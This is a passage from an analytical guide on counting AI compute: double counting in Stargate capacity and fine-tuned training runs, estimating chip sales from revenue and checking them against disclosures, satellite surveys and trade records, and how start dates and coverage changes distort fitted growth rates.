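| Stargate's launch, January | 10 | The whole commitment |
| OpenAI and Oracle, July | 4.5 | An agreement that counts toward the 10 |
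| Oracle and OpenAI, September | over 5.5 | Abilene, a possible expansion nearby and three new sites |
| OpenAI, September | nearly 7 | All planned Stargate capacity so far, including two more sites and projects with CoreWeave |
| Vantage, a data center developer | 1.4 | Shackelford County, Texas, one of the three new sites with Oracle |

These figures add up to about 28 gigawatts, almost three times the 10-gigawatt commitment. OpenAI's *Stargate advances with 4.5 GW partnership with Oracle* describes the July agreement as progress toward that commitment, not an addition to it. The planned capacity at Shackelford County appears in the developer's figure, the joint figure from Oracle (2025) and the running total from OpenAI (2025).

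Some news reports also attributed capacity to the wrong sites. Axios' *OpenAI announces five new sites for Stargate data center project* (2025) attributed all seven gigawatts to the five new sites, but their total was probably closer to five. Oracle's figure of 5.5 gigawatts covered three of the new sites, Abilene and a possible expansion of Abilene. Subtracting 1.2 gigawatts for Abilene and 0.6 for the expansion leaves 3.7 for the three new sites. OpenAI said the other two could reach 1.5 between them, for a total of about 5.2. Constellation Research's *Stargate ramps as OpenAI, Oracle, Softbank outline 5 new data centers* (2025) attributed Oracle's 5.5 gigawatts to Abilene alone.

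The figures may also measure different kinds of power. IT power supplies the computing equipment, while facility power also covers cooling and lighting. Vantage's 1.4 gigawatts are IT power, which Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) converts to about 2 gigawatts of facility power. The 0.6-gigawatt difference is as large as all the Stargate capacity operating in April 2026, when plans for the seven sites totaled over 9 gigawatts.

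Analysts should also record how far each project has progressed:

- Announced capacity is a public plan, which may not have a site or financing.
- Contracted capacity has a signed agreement behind it, for example to buy chips or rent a data center.
- Built capacity is in a finished building, but the chips may not be running. Vantage's delivery date for its first Shackelford building is when the tenant gets the building, not when computing starts.
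- Operating capacity is running and available to users.

Each project should count only at its latest stage, because operating capacity was announced earlier and could otherwise be counted twice. Air Street Press's *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) separates deployed, installing and announced chips, and does not count a tenant's chips if it has already counted them under the operator. For Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 systems, it found 100,128 GPUs deployed, 308,640 being installed and 1.66 million announced by July 2026. Counting all of these as deployed would overstate the deployed number about 20-fold.

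The same index puts OpenAI's contracted compute at 26 gigawatts, based on agreements for chips from Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom. Some of those chips will probably go into Stargate sites, so adding Stargate's 10 gigawatts to the 26 would count some capacity twice, once under its chip supplier and once under its site.

Canceled plans can also cause double counting. OpenAI planned to expand Abilene from 1.2 to 2.1 gigawatts but later decided to put the extra capacity elsewhere. Microsoft then took the adjacent 0.9-gigawatt site. An analyst who keeps the old OpenAI plan and adds both Microsoft's project and OpenAI's replacement sites will count 0.9 gigawatts too many.

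### Models trained from the same base

Totals of training compute can also count the same compute more than once. Developers often train one large base model and then make several products from it by fine-tuning, which means training it further on a smaller set of data. Each product's cumulative compute includes the base run.

Suppose the base run takes 10 × 10²⁵ operations and a developer fine-tunes three models from it, using 1 × 10²⁵ operations for each. Every model has a cumulative total of 11 × 10²⁵. Adding the three gives 33 × 10²⁵, but the chips performed only 10 + 3 = 13 × 10²⁵ operations. With B for the base run, E for the fine-tuning of each model and n for the number of models:

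sum of cumulative totals = n × (B + E)

operations performed = B + n × E

With ten models, the sum is 5.5 times too high. The error grows with the number of models, so a year with many releases can look like a surge in training. If the developer trains the base and releases one model in the first year, it performs 11 × 10²⁵ operations. If it releases three more from the same base in the second year, it performs 3 × 10²⁵ that year. The sum of cumulative totals for each year's releases triples from 11 to 33 × 10²⁵, although the number of operations performed falls by 73%.

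Official rules often count the base run for each model because they are meant to decide which models to regulate. This makes sense, since a model's abilities depend on all of its training. California's SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including the original run and later fine-tuning, according to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) and the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. All three models in the example exceed that threshold. SB 1047, an earlier California bill that the governor vetoed, had a separate test for fine-tuned models. According to the California Assembly, the fine-tuning alone had to use at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations, so none of the three would have met that test.

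The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) set different rules for the original developer and for other companies. If the original developer fine-tunes its own model, the result counts as part of the same model. Another company normally becomes responsible for a modified model only if its modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. In the example, fine-tuning uses only a tenth. But if that company can't find out or estimate the original figure, and the original model is in the EU's "systemic risk" class, the limit becomes a third of 10²⁵ operations. The fine-tuning in the example would use three times that limit.

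Under the EU rules, a developer that starts from existing model weights has to include the compute that produced them in the new model's reported total. A developer that uses distillation, in which a new model learns from an existing model's outputs, doesn't have to include the compute used to train the existing model. But it does have to count the compute used to generate training data that is not public, including discarded samples. If five models learn from the same private dataset, all five totals can include the compute used to generate it.

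To add up training compute, an analyst needs a record of each run and the models that came from it. The total should count the compute for each base run and shared dataset once, then add the extra compute for each model. The EU totals leave out failed experiments and safety tests, so an index of all research compute would have to add those separately.

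## Checking compute totals against independent evidence

A total with no double counting can still be wrong, because most chip designers don't publish how many chips they sell. Analysts estimate unit sales from revenue and prices, then look for independent evidence to check their estimates.

### From revenue to chip counts

Nvidia reports its revenue from AI computing every quarter, but rarely how many chips of each type it sold. Epoch AI works backwards from the revenue:

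number of chips = compute revenue × hardware share × this chip's share / average price

In the fiscal year from February 2024 to January 2025, Nvidia's compute revenue was $102.3 billion. Epoch AI assumes that 95–99% of such revenue comes from hardware, and the rest from software and cloud services. It estimates that H20s brought in about 13% of revenue while Nvidia could sell them, at an average price of $12,200 in 2024. Taking 97% as the hardware share gives:

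$102.3 billion × 0.97 × 0.13 / $12,200 = 1.06 million H20s

Only the revenue comes from Nvidia's accounts. The 13% comes mostly from China's share of Nvidia's sales, and the price from press reports. Epoch AI puts the 2024 price between $10,000 and $15,000, so the count could range from 0.86 million to 1.29 million based on price alone.

Analysts combine the uncertainties with a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws a random value for each uncertain input, calculates the number of chips, and repeats this many times. The median result is the estimate, and the middle 90% of results is its range. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, most of these ranges extend by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction.

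The width of a range depends on whether errors in different periods are related. If each quarter's estimate has a typical error of 20% and the four errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the typical error for the year is about 10%. If the analyst has set the price too high all year, the errors don't cancel and the error for the year stays at 20%. Epoch AI links the periods of 2025 in its smuggling estimate for this reason.

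The H20 count agrees with a February 2025 Reuters report, in which analysts put 2024 shipments at about 1 million, for over $12 billion. This agreement is weak evidence because Epoch AI used the report as one of its sources for the H20 price.

For Google's TPUs, there isn't even a well-reported price. Google buys them from Broadcom, and Epoch AI estimates what Broadcom charges from its production cost and profit margin:

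price = production cost / (1 − margin)

A chip that costs $1,000 to make sells for $2,500 at a 60% margin, $2,000 at 50% and $2,857 at 65%. The chip count implied by a given amount of spending therefore varies by up to 43% across the plausible range of margins.

### Nvidia's shipment figures

Jensen Huang's statement about shipments through October 2025 allows a direct check of the compute total for Nvidia. His figure of 6 million Blackwells counted dies, and each package has two, so the table uses 3 million packages at 2.5 H100e each.

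| Shipped through October 2025, excluding China | Nvidia | Epoch AI's model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (H100 and H200) | 4.0 million | 4.3 million | +8% |
| Blackwell | 3.0 million | 2.54 million | −15% |
| Both, in chips | 7.0 million | 6.84 million | −2% |
| Both, in H100e | 11.5 million | 10.7 million | −7% |

The total number of chips looks almost exactly right because the undercount of Blackwells nearly offsets the overcount of Hoppers. The two errors cancel less well in H100 equivalents (H100e), where each missing Blackwell counts for more than each extra Hopper.

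One possible cause is that the model assigns too much revenue to Hopper and too little to Blackwell. At Epoch AI's prices, the 300,000 extra Hoppers represent almost $9 billion, enough to buy about 220,000 Blackwells. Moving that money would raise the Blackwell count to 2.76 million and close only about half the gap. The rest could come from too high a Blackwell price, since the model prices every Blackwell as part of a GB200 or GB300 system, and standalone chips are cheaper. Rounding is unlikely to explain the gap, because 2.54 million packages contain 5.1 million dies, not 6 million.

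Huang also said that Nvidia had earned $100 billion from the 4 million Hoppers, or $25,000 each. Epoch AI's revenue split assigns about $126 billion to them. Some of the difference may come from rounding, revenue from server parts, or sales of the L40, a lesser chip. Epoch AI's model leaves out the L40, so its sales are counted as Hopper revenue.

### Adjusting a model to fit the check

Epoch AI's *Changelog* reports that the analysts found a bug in their Nvidia code in January 2026. The code used higher prices for 2024 and 2025 than they intended, which lowered the chip count. Fixing it apparently raised the number of H100s and H200s above Nvidia's figure. The analysts then raised their price assumptions slightly, which left the cumulative count almost where it had been before the fix.

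Calibrating to Nvidia's own figure probably made Epoch AI's estimate more accurate. Nvidia knows how many chips it sold, while press reports in 2024 put the price of an H100 anywhere from $20,000 to $40,000. Epoch AI had a separate reason to raise its assumed price, because Nvidia sells some GPUs inside complete servers, which bring in more revenue per chip.

The Hopper figure can no longer serve as an independent test, because the analysts chose prices that keep the count close to 4 million. The match is therefore weak evidence that the rest of the model is right. Epoch AI cites Nvidia's disclosures as corroboration for its estimates, but this overstates how well they support the Hopper estimate.

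Calibration can also hide an error in another input. Suppose a company sells 4 million chips at $25,000 each, for $100 billion. An analyst wrongly attributes $120 billion of revenue to the chips and estimates that 4.8 million were sold. The company then announces the true number, and the analyst raises the assumed price to $30,000 to match it. The count is now correct, but the revenue and the price are both wrong. If the analyst gets the next period's revenue right, at $25 billion, the model will give about 833,000 chips instead of 1 million.

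The Blackwell figure is still a useful test because Epoch AI decided not to resolve the 15% mismatch between it and the model's estimate. Analysts could also use Nvidia's next disclosure to test the Hopper prices, if they record their estimate before seeing the disclosure.

### How the Trainium2 estimate went wrong

Estimates made without a company figure to calibrate against can be much too high, as happened with Amazon's Trainium2. In *AI Chip Sales Documentation*, You, Somala and Edelman (2025) estimated that Amazon's two large sites for Anthropic had 1.3 million Trainium2s. They judged that this was about half of all Trainium2s, which gave a total of 2.5 million, with a plausible range of 2 to 3 million. In February 2026 Amazon disclosed a total of just over 1.4 million, and Epoch AI adopted that number on 23 March.

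Both inputs were wrong. The later figures in the table come from Epoch AI's current site estimates and Amazon's total.

| | First estimate | Later figures |
|---|---|---|
| Trainium2s at the two sites | 1.3 million | 1.03 million |
| Sites' share of all Trainium2s | 52% | 74% |
| Total | 2.5 million | 1.4 million |

Measured in logarithms, the share accounts for about 60% of the error and the number of chips at the sites for the other 40%.

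The share was too low partly because of how You and colleagues read the evidence. Amazon's revenue from renting out Trainium2s had grown by 150% in one quarter, as the new sites came online. If the sites produced all of that growth, they brought in at least 60% of the revenue at the end of the quarter (1.5 / 2.5). You and colleagues concluded that the sites held more than half of the rented chips, then assumed they held about half of the whole stock. Dividing by a low share gives a high total, so choosing a low share is less cautious than it may seem.

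The site count was too high because it relied on Amazon's stated plan to have 1 million chips at the larger site, in Indiana, by the end of 2025. Epoch AI now estimates that the site had about 714,000 in late December.

One piece of evidence did point to a lower total. In early 2025, Morgan Stanley used the supply of advanced chip packaging to forecast that Amazon's suppliers would make 1.1 to 1.4 million Trainium2s that year. You et al. thought this was too low. Epoch AI's current estimate for 2025 is 1.1 million.

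The original range of 2 to 3 million didn't include the true figure because it didn't allow for a share as high as 74%. When Epoch AI redid the calculation with wider assumptions, it got 1.9 million, with a 90% range of 1.3 to 2.7 million, which includes Amazon's figure only near the bottom. Epoch AI also assumes that the two sites hold 70% to 85% of Anthropic's Trainium2s. At the midpoint, Anthropic would have about 1.3 million, leaving under 100,000 of Amazon's disclosed total for Amazon's own services and all other customers, so at least one of these figures is probably still wrong.

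The correction removed about 1.1 million chips, or 0.7 million H100e. That is nearly half of the original Trainium2 estimate but less than 4% of the world total, so a check on the world total would probably have missed the error.

### How the TPU mix changed computing power

In January 2026 Epoch AI also revised its estimates for Google, after experts said that production moves to each new TPU generation faster than the model assumed. The revision raised estimated computing power by 36%, but the estimated number of chips by only 5% and their estimated total cost by 3%.

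A simplified example shows how this can happen. Suppose an old chip costs $2,500 and counts as 0.2 H100e, while a new one costs $4,000 and counts as 0.9. If Google spends $100 million on old chips, it gets 40,000 chips, or 8,000 H100e. If the analyst instead assigns a fifth of that spending to new chips, Google gets 32,000 old chips and 5,000 new ones. The number of chips falls by 7.5%, but computing power rises by 36%, to 10,900 H100e. In the actual revision, the number of chips rose slightly, partly because Epoch AI also lowered its estimate of Broadcom's margin, so the same money bought more chips.

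Checking against Google's spending or a leaked chip count would not have revealed this error, because both hardly changed. To check a total in H100e, analysts need evidence of which chips a company bought as well as how many. The new estimate of the mix still relies heavily on conversations with experts, and Google has published nothing that would confirm it.

Prices are easier to compare. Epoch AI's median estimates for three older TPUs ($2,700, $6,000 and $4,100) are close to those of a semiconductor research firm ($3,000, $6,000 and $4,000). But for the TPU v7, the firm estimated $8,000 and Epoch $12,000. Two other reports, at $12,000 and $13,000, support the higher price. If the firm is right, the same spending would have bought 50% more TPU v7s, the most powerful chips in the series.

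### OpenAI's compute from power and from spending

When a company has disclosed two different quantities, an analyst can estimate its compute from each. Epoch AI did this for OpenAI, which used 0.6 gigawatts at the end of 2024 and an estimated 1.9 gigawatts a year later. To estimate compute from power, Epoch AI assumes that OpenAI's new capacity each year has the same mix of chips as Nvidia's sales, after a short lag, and divides the power by the watts each chip needs to get the number of chips.

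The spending method starts from OpenAI's reported cloud bills of $6.8 billion in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025. It converts them to an annual rate of spending at the end of each year, then divides by the cost of renting one H100e for a year:

H100e = annual rate of spending / (price per H100e-hour × 8,760 hours)

| Method | End of 2024 | End of 2025 | Growth | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
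| Power | 384,000 H100e | 1.74 million H100e | 4.5-fold | 5.5 months |
| Cloud spending | 506,000 H100e | 1.64 million H100e | 3.2-fold | 7.1 months |

The two estimates for the end of 2025 differ by only 6%. For the end of 2024 they differ by 32%, in the opposite direction, so the growth factors differ by 40%. Comparing only the 2025 estimates would make OpenAI's growth seem much better established than it is.

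Epoch AI prefers the power method because OpenAI gave year-end figures for its power capacity. A full-year bill doesn't show the rate of spending in December. Anthropic spent $2.5 billion in 2024 and $6.8 billion in 2025, so its rate at the end of 2024 could have been between $2.5 billion and $5 billion a year, depending on when the growth happened. At $1.95 per H100e-hour, that would pay for 146,000 to 293,000 H100e.

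The 90% ranges for OpenAI at the end of 2024 overlap (276,000 to 485,000 from power, 297,000 to 773,000 from spending), so the two estimates are consistent. Growth could still be more certain than the level in either year if the same error affects both years. For example, if OpenAI's figures include power for cooling, both power estimates are too high by about the same proportion, and the growth factor is unaffected. An error in the rental price for only one year would distort the growth factor estimated from spending.

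The close agreement for 2025 is also slightly weaker evidence than it looks, because it depends on how Epoch AI interpreted the 1.9 gigawatts. Epoch AI took the figure to mean power for computing equipment rather than for whole facilities, partly because the whole-facility reading gave a surprisingly low result of just over 1 million H100e.

Power capacity and spending agree less well for Anthropic. An OpenAI memo to investors put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts at the end of 2025, about three-quarters of OpenAI's, but Anthropic spent only 42% as much as OpenAI on cloud compute that year. Cheaper chips or rapid growth late in the year could explain the difference. OpenAI may also have misjudged its competitor's capacity.

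### Counting from satellite images

Data centers offer a check that doesn't start from company revenue. Epoch AI finds cooling equipment in satellite images, estimates how much heat it can remove, and converts that to power for computing:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units / cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from other equipment, such as power supplies and lighting. At a Google building in Omaha, the analysts saw seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. Their model gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. The water flow listed in a permit for the towers converts to about 212 megawatts.

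Where Epoch AI had another reference value, such as a power estimate based on the number of chips, the model's estimates were between 77% and 118% of that value. But the analysts had tuned the model on these cases, so errors at new sites may be larger. They expect 80% of their IT power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Misidentifying cooling equipment can cause a much larger error. For example, the model estimated 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft building in Wisconsin, which was unrealistic for its size, because the analysts had mistaken air-cooled condensers for cooling towers.

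By September 2026 the survey covered 86 sites and an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI. By 3 December the share was 46%. The compute at these sites is a minimum for the world total, so if it had exceeded the total in the sales figures, those figures would have to be too low.

The survey is much less useful for detecting a sales total that is too high. Epoch AI calculates coverage by dividing the compute at the sites by its own sales estimate. If that estimate were 20% too high, true coverage would be 53% instead of 44%, and the analysts could not detect the error from the 86 sites. They also often infer which chips a site contains from their data on chip ownership, so an error in the chip mix can affect both sides of the comparison. The power estimates from satellite images avoid this problem, so converting chip sales to power and comparing them with the sites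 in megawatts would be a better test.

### Mismatched trade records

When goods cross a border legally, the exporting and importing countries should both record them. In 2024–25 China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips.

The $3.2 billion gap can be compared with Epoch AI's earlier estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100e. In the alleged Supermicro scheme, $2.5 billion of servers contained about 141,000 H100e. At that ratio, the gap would be about 180,000 H100e, or a little over a quarter of the estimate. That amount is plausible for one smuggling route, but it would also be plausible if the total smuggled were 300,000 or a million.

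Trade records have their own errors. In October 2026 Malaysian customs officers seized 30 AI servers, worth about $12.2 million, that a smuggling ring had declared as electric components (Associated Press, *Malaysia seizes servers with advanced AI chips suspected of violating export controls*, 2026). If smugglers also lie to customs at the destination, neither country records a server and there is no gap between their records. When there is a gap, it can have an innocent cause, such as goods in transit or different ways of valuing a shipment. Trade categories are also broad. Tom's Hardware describes a jump in Taiwan's exports to Malaysia after the US tightened its chip controls in 2023, but the data cover "computer systems", which need not contain AI chips.

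Serial numbers are more precise. The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* (2026) reports that the Taiwanese server maker Gigabyte traced a rack of 72 Blackwell GPUs in Shanghai to a customer in Malaysia who had received it in late 2025. This shows where one rack went, but the rack holds only about 180 H100e.

### A procedure for checking a compute total

1. Write down what the total covers, including the unit, the date, and whether the chips are sold, delivered or running. Note what it leaves out. Epoch AI's sales total omits smaller designers, which it thinks account for less than 10% of the world's AI compute.
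2. Separate the figures that companies disclosed from the analyst's assumptions. Recalculate the total with the least certain assumption at each end of its plausible range.
3. Look for a figure from another kind of evidence, such as power, spending or customs records, and convert it to the same unit and date.
4. Read the methodology and the list of corrections to find out whether the analyst used that figure to set a price or a share. If so, look for another one.
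5. Compare each chip type or company as well as the total, and make sure that the parts add up, since a failure to subtract Oracle's chips once raised Epoch AI's world total by about 5%.
6. Calculate growth separately with each method. Don't take the first year from one and the last year from another.
7. If the figures disagree by more than their stated ranges allow, work out which input would have to change, and by how much, before adjusting any of them.

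## Choosing the start date and fitting the growth rate

Even when every total is right, an analyst still has to choose which period to fit a trend to. With the same data, that choice can change the estimated doubling time by two months or more.

### Fitting a line to logarithms

A quantity that multiplies by the same factor every year forms a straight line once the analyst takes logarithms:

ln x = a + b × t

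Here x is the quantity, t is the time in years and b is the slope. The yearly growth factor g is e^b. The usual method, least squares, picks the line with the smallest sum of squared vertical distances to the observations. Its slope is:

b = Σ (t − mean t) × (ln x − mean ln x) / Σ (t − mean t)²

This formula multiplies each observation by its distance from the middle date, so the first and last observations affect the slope most. In a series of 16 quarters, an error in the last quarter changes the slope 15 times as much as the same percentage error in either of the two middle quarters.

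If the growth rate changed partway through the series, one line may fit neither part well. The analyst can then set a breakpoint, a date at which the slope may change, and fit a line on each side. But anyone who tries every possible date and keeps the one with the largest change in slope will find an apparent change in almost any noisy series. A breakpoint is more convincing if there is an outside reason for it, such as a new product, and if moving it by a quarter or two gives a similar result.

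### A surge followed by steady growth

Suppose yearly chip sales grow sixfold once and then 2.5-fold a year. The table shows the stock of chips both starting from zero in year 1 and including 30 units that companies already owned.

| Year | Sales | Growth | Stock from zero | Growth | Stock with 30 older units | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | | 10 | | 40 | |
| 2 | 60 | 6.0 | 70 | 7.0 | 100 | 2.5 |
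| 3 | 150 | 2.5 | 220 | 3.1 | 250 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 375 | 2.5 | 595 | 2.7 | 625 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 938 | 2.5 | 1,533 | 2.6 | 1,563 | 2.5 |

The next table gives average yearly growth up to year 5, calculated from the first and last values.

| Start year | Sales | Stock from zero | Stock with older units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.1 (7.3 months) | 3.5 (6.6 months) | 2.5 (9.1 months) |
| 2 | 2.5 (9.1 months) | 2.8 (8.1 months) | 2.5 (9.1 months) |
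| 3 | 2.5 (9.1 months) | 2.6 (8.6 months) | 2.5 (9.1 months) |
| 4 | 2.5 (9.1 months) | 2.6 (8.8 months) | 2.5 (9.1 months) |

Starting in year 1 makes sales appear to double every 7.3 months, although they have not grown that fast since year 2. A least-squares line gives 3.0-fold annual growth instead of 3.1 because it also uses the years in between. The stock that starts from zero grows even faster at first because it leaves out the older chips. When those chips are included, the sixfold jump in sales produces no surge in the stock.

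*From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (Second Thoughts, 2026) claims that the world's AI computing capacity has grown 1,000-fold since the beginning of 2022, and leaving out older chips may explain why the figure is so high. In Epoch AI's February 2025 data, Nvidia's installed GPUs alone were equal to about 340,000 H100s at the end of 2021. The 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025 are about 60 times as much, and even another doubling by mid-2026 would bring the increase to only 120-fold. But a cumulative total that starts from zero in 2022 has a first entry of 47,000 H100e, and 20 million is 430 times that.

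### Why Epoch AI's three growth rates differ

| Published | Growth per year | What grew | Makers | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | 2.3 (10 months) | Stock of installed chips, minus failures | Nvidia | 2019 |
| January 2026 | 3.3 (7 months) | Flow of chips sold each quarter | Nvidia; Google from late 2022; AMD, Amazon and Huawei from 2024 | 2022 |
| October 2026 | 2.5 (9 months) | Flow of chips sold each quarter | All the makers Epoch AI tracks | 2024 |

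Epoch AI published the quarterly estimates behind the January figure, so anyone can refit them. The results below are least-squares fits to that table.

| Quarters in the fit | Nvidia only | All makers |
|---|---|---|
| First quarter of 2022 to fourth quarter of 2025, both unfinished | 2.8 (8.0 months) | 3.4 (6.8 months) |
| Second quarter of 2022 to third quarter of 2025 | 3.3 (6.9 months) | 3.9 (6.1 months) |
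| First quarter of 2024 to third quarter of 2025 | 2.7 (8.3 months) | 2.7 (8.3 months) |

The data for the fourth quarter of 2025 were incomplete. Nvidia's figures stopped on 26 October and Google's on 2 November, and AMD had no entry, so the recorded total fell to 1.5 million H100e from 3.9 million the quarter before. Including this quarter in the fit lowers the growth rate from 3.9 to 3.4. The published rate of 3.3 is much closer to 3.4, which suggests that Epoch AI included the incomplete quarter.

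Moving the start from 2022 to 2024 lengthens the doubling time by 1.4 months for Nvidia alone and by 2.2 months for all makers. The effect is larger for all makers because the later start also removes the false growth from makers that joined the dataset partway through. The remaining 0.8 months between this fit and the October figure come from later quarters and revised data. The start date therefore explains most of the change from 7 to 9 months, and the unfinished quarter hides part of its effect.

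The start date explains almost none of the gap between the February and January figures, because starting the February series at the end of 2021 instead of 2019 leaves its growth rate at 2.3. Limiting the January data to Nvidia lowers growth by about 15%. Most of the remaining gap comes from comparing a stock with a flow, as the next table shows for Nvidia. The table's stock for the January data is the February estimate for the end of 2021 plus the sales in the January data, with no retirements subtracted.

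| Nvidia's growth per year | February 2025 data | January 2026 data |
|---|---|---|
| Stock, end of 2021 to end of 2024 | 2.3 | 2.5 |
| Yearly additions, 2022 to 2024 | 2.2 | 3.4 |

The two datasets nearly agree on the stock but not on the flow. The February data imply that Nvidia's installed base grew by about 526,000 H100s in 2022, whereas the January data put sales that year at about 290,000 H100e. A low first-year figure makes later sales growth look much faster, but it affects the stock less because the stock also includes chips from earlier years.

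Readers can easily apply the January rate to the wrong quantity. Business Today's *Hidden AI cost*, citing Stanford University's AI Index 2026, reports that the world's capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year to 17.1 million H100e. The 17.1 million is a stock, but the 3.3-fold rate describes quarterly sales. Epoch AI estimated that in 2025 the stock tripled while newly installed compute grew 2.7-fold, so the stock grew faster than the flow, as in year 3 of the example.

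The published uncertainty ranges don't cover the choice of start date, so October's 2.5 can lie outside January's 90% interval of 2.7 to 4.1. Epoch AI calculated the January interval from the standard error of the slope, which normally assumes that deviations from the line are independent. In the fit without unfinished quarters, three quarters in a row fall below the line, the next eight lie above it and the last two fall below it again, a pattern typical of a straight line fitted to a curved series.

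### Makers and sites that enter partway

If a dataset starts covering some chipmakers later than others, its total shows growth that didn't happen. In the January table, total sales rose by 73% between the last quarter of 2023 and the first quarter of 2024. Sales by Nvidia and Google, the only makers with data for both quarters, rose by 30%. Most of the jump came from AMD, Amazon and Huawei, which sold chips in 2023 but have no entries for that year.

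Epoch AI judged the effect on growth to be minimal on the grounds that these three companies made up less than 10% of production in early 2024. But in its own table they account for 25% of that quarter's H100e. That share is inflated because the table spreads Amazon's Trainium2 chips evenly over 2024, although they only became available late in the year. Without those chips, the share is still 18%.

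From the first quarter of 2023 to the third quarter of 2025, the full table gives growth of 3.75-fold a year, a doubling time of 6.3 months. Nvidia and Google alone give 3.37-fold and 6.8 months. Adding the other makers partway through therefore has a modest but not negligible effect. Analysts can avoid it by starting when all the makers have data, as the October trend does, or by calculating growth between each pair of consecutive periods only from makers present in both.

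Surveys of data centers have the same problem. The coverage of Epoch AI's site survey recently rose from 44% to 46%. If that rise came only from finding older sites that the analysts had missed, the total across sites would grow by about 5% even though no chips had been added.

### Lulls between chip generations

Chip sales grow unevenly. Buyers may wait for the next generation while the maker winds down the current one, and sales then jump when the new chips arrive. The January table has two periods when Nvidia's growth rate wasn't a useful estimate of the trend. Its quarterly sales rose only from 71,000 to 77,000 H100e between the second and fourth quarters of 2022, a rate of 17% a year. In the second quarter of 2023, as H100 sales took off, they rose 2.3-fold, which would be 28-fold if it continued for a year.

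The same surge can also appear in different years. The table shows the growth of Nvidia's installed stock in Epoch AI's February data.

| | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of the stock | 2.1 | 2.5 | 2.4 | 2.6 | 1.7 | 2.7 |

In this series, growth slows sharply in 2023, even though sales grew roughly sixfold that year. The installed stock was already large, and much of the surge appears in 2024 because the analysts assumed that chips took three months to start running.

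In October 2026, Epoch AI saw some signs that growth had slowed further since 2024. It cautioned that the slowdown was not statistically significant, so random variation could plausibly explain it. The data also included no sales of Rubin, Nvidia's next generation, which had recently begun shipping, because Nvidia had not recorded any by the end of its latest fiscal quarter in July.

A small lull can produce such a slowdown. Suppose sales grow 2.5-fold a year, but buyers postpone a fifth of their orders in the latest quarter. Fitting the last eight quarters then gives growth of 2.3-fold a year and a doubling time of 9.9 months, while fitting only the last four gives 1.9-fold and 12.8 months. If the postponed orders return with Rubin sales, the slowdown will mostly disappear. However, failing to find a statistically significant slowdown doesn't show that growth is steady, because a real slowdown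 would also be hard to detect in so few quarters.

Switching to a new chip generation can instead exaggerate growth, because each generation provides that boost only once. The computing power of Broadcom's TPU shipments doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, a rate of 16-fold a year. According to Epoch AI, the company shipped about 800,000 chips with 2 million H100e in the third quarter, or about 2.5 H100e per chip, up from about 2.1.

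Some jumps come from the way analysts divide up yearly estimates. You et al. had mostly annual or half-yearly figures for Amazon and Huawei, which the quarterly table spreads evenly within each period. Recorded Trainium2 sales therefore stay at 125,000 a quarter throughout 2024, then rise to 425,000 in the first quarter of 2025. Amazon and Huawei account for about 30% of that quarter's recorded increase in all makers' sales. For Nvidia and Google, Epoch AI converts fiscal quarters to calendar quarters by assuming constant sales within each, which makes it harder to date any real turning point.

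### Record-holders

The largest system in the world can grow at a different rate from the world total. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) collected data on 500 systems from 2019 to 2025 and found that performance had doubled every nine months, or grown 2.5-fold a year. They fitted their line to the 16-bit performance of 57 systems that were among the world's ten most powerful when they started running. This growth rate for leading new systems matches the October figure for worldwide sales only by coincidence.

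If companies have ten sites of equal size and build 15 more like them, total capacity grows 2.5-fold while the record for the largest site stays the same. If they put all the new chips into one new site instead, the total still grows 2.5-fold, but the record grows 15-fold.

Pilz and colleagues estimate that they found only 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity. This is a serious weakness for estimating total capacity, but less so for tracking the largest system, since the largest systems attract the most attention. They attribute the growth of the leading systems about equally to the number of chips and the performance per chip, each of which rose 1.6-fold a year.

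Their result also depends on the start date and on which systems count as leading. They started in 2019 because their earlier data were too sparse, although several systems from 2017 and 2018 were well above the later trend. In January 2019 the leader was Summit, an American government machine with 27,648 Nvidia GPUs. By March 2025 the leader was xAI's Colossus, with 200,000 GPUs and over 50 times the performance. Performance grew only about 1.9-fold a year between these two systems, a doubling time of nearly 13 months.

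Over short periods, moving the start date by even a few weeks can change the measured growth rate. In Epoch AI's record of the largest data centers, a Google site led with 80,000 H100e on 11 August 2024, Colossus 1 reached 100,000 on 2 September, and an Amazon site for Anthropic reached 300,000 in June 2025. The capacity of the largest site up to June 2025 doubled every 5.4 months if measured from the Google site, but every 6.1 months if measured from Colossus 1, three weeks later.

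### What to publish with a growth rate

Someone who wants to reproduce a growth rate needs to know:

- the quantity and unit, whether it is a stock or a flow, and whether the chips are sold or running;
- which makers or sites the data cover in each period, and how the analyst handled new entries;
- the first and last dates, the length of each period, and whether any period is unfinished;
- the fitting method, and the reason for any breakpoint;
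- what the uncertainty range covers, and how the result changes with other reasonable start dates;
- the version of the data, with the code if possible.

The dataset version matters because a revision, such as Epoch AI's changes to its TPU and Trainium2 estimates, can change the growth rate that the same method gives for the same quarters.

It is also useful to fit the trend to other subsets of the data. For the computation used to train AI models, Epoch AI fitted separate trends to notable models, frontier models, top language models and the leading companies' top models. All four pointed to growth of 4- to 5-fold a year, and this agreement is better evidence for the growth rate than a narrow interval around one fitted line.

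A complete statement of a growth rate can fit in one sentence, such as "The number of H100-equivalents that Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei sold per quarter grew 2.7-fold a year from the first quarter of 2024 to the third quarter of 2025, according to a least-squares line fitted to the logarithms of the totals for seven complete quarters in Epoch AI's table of 28 January 2026."

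## Effective compute and gains counted twice
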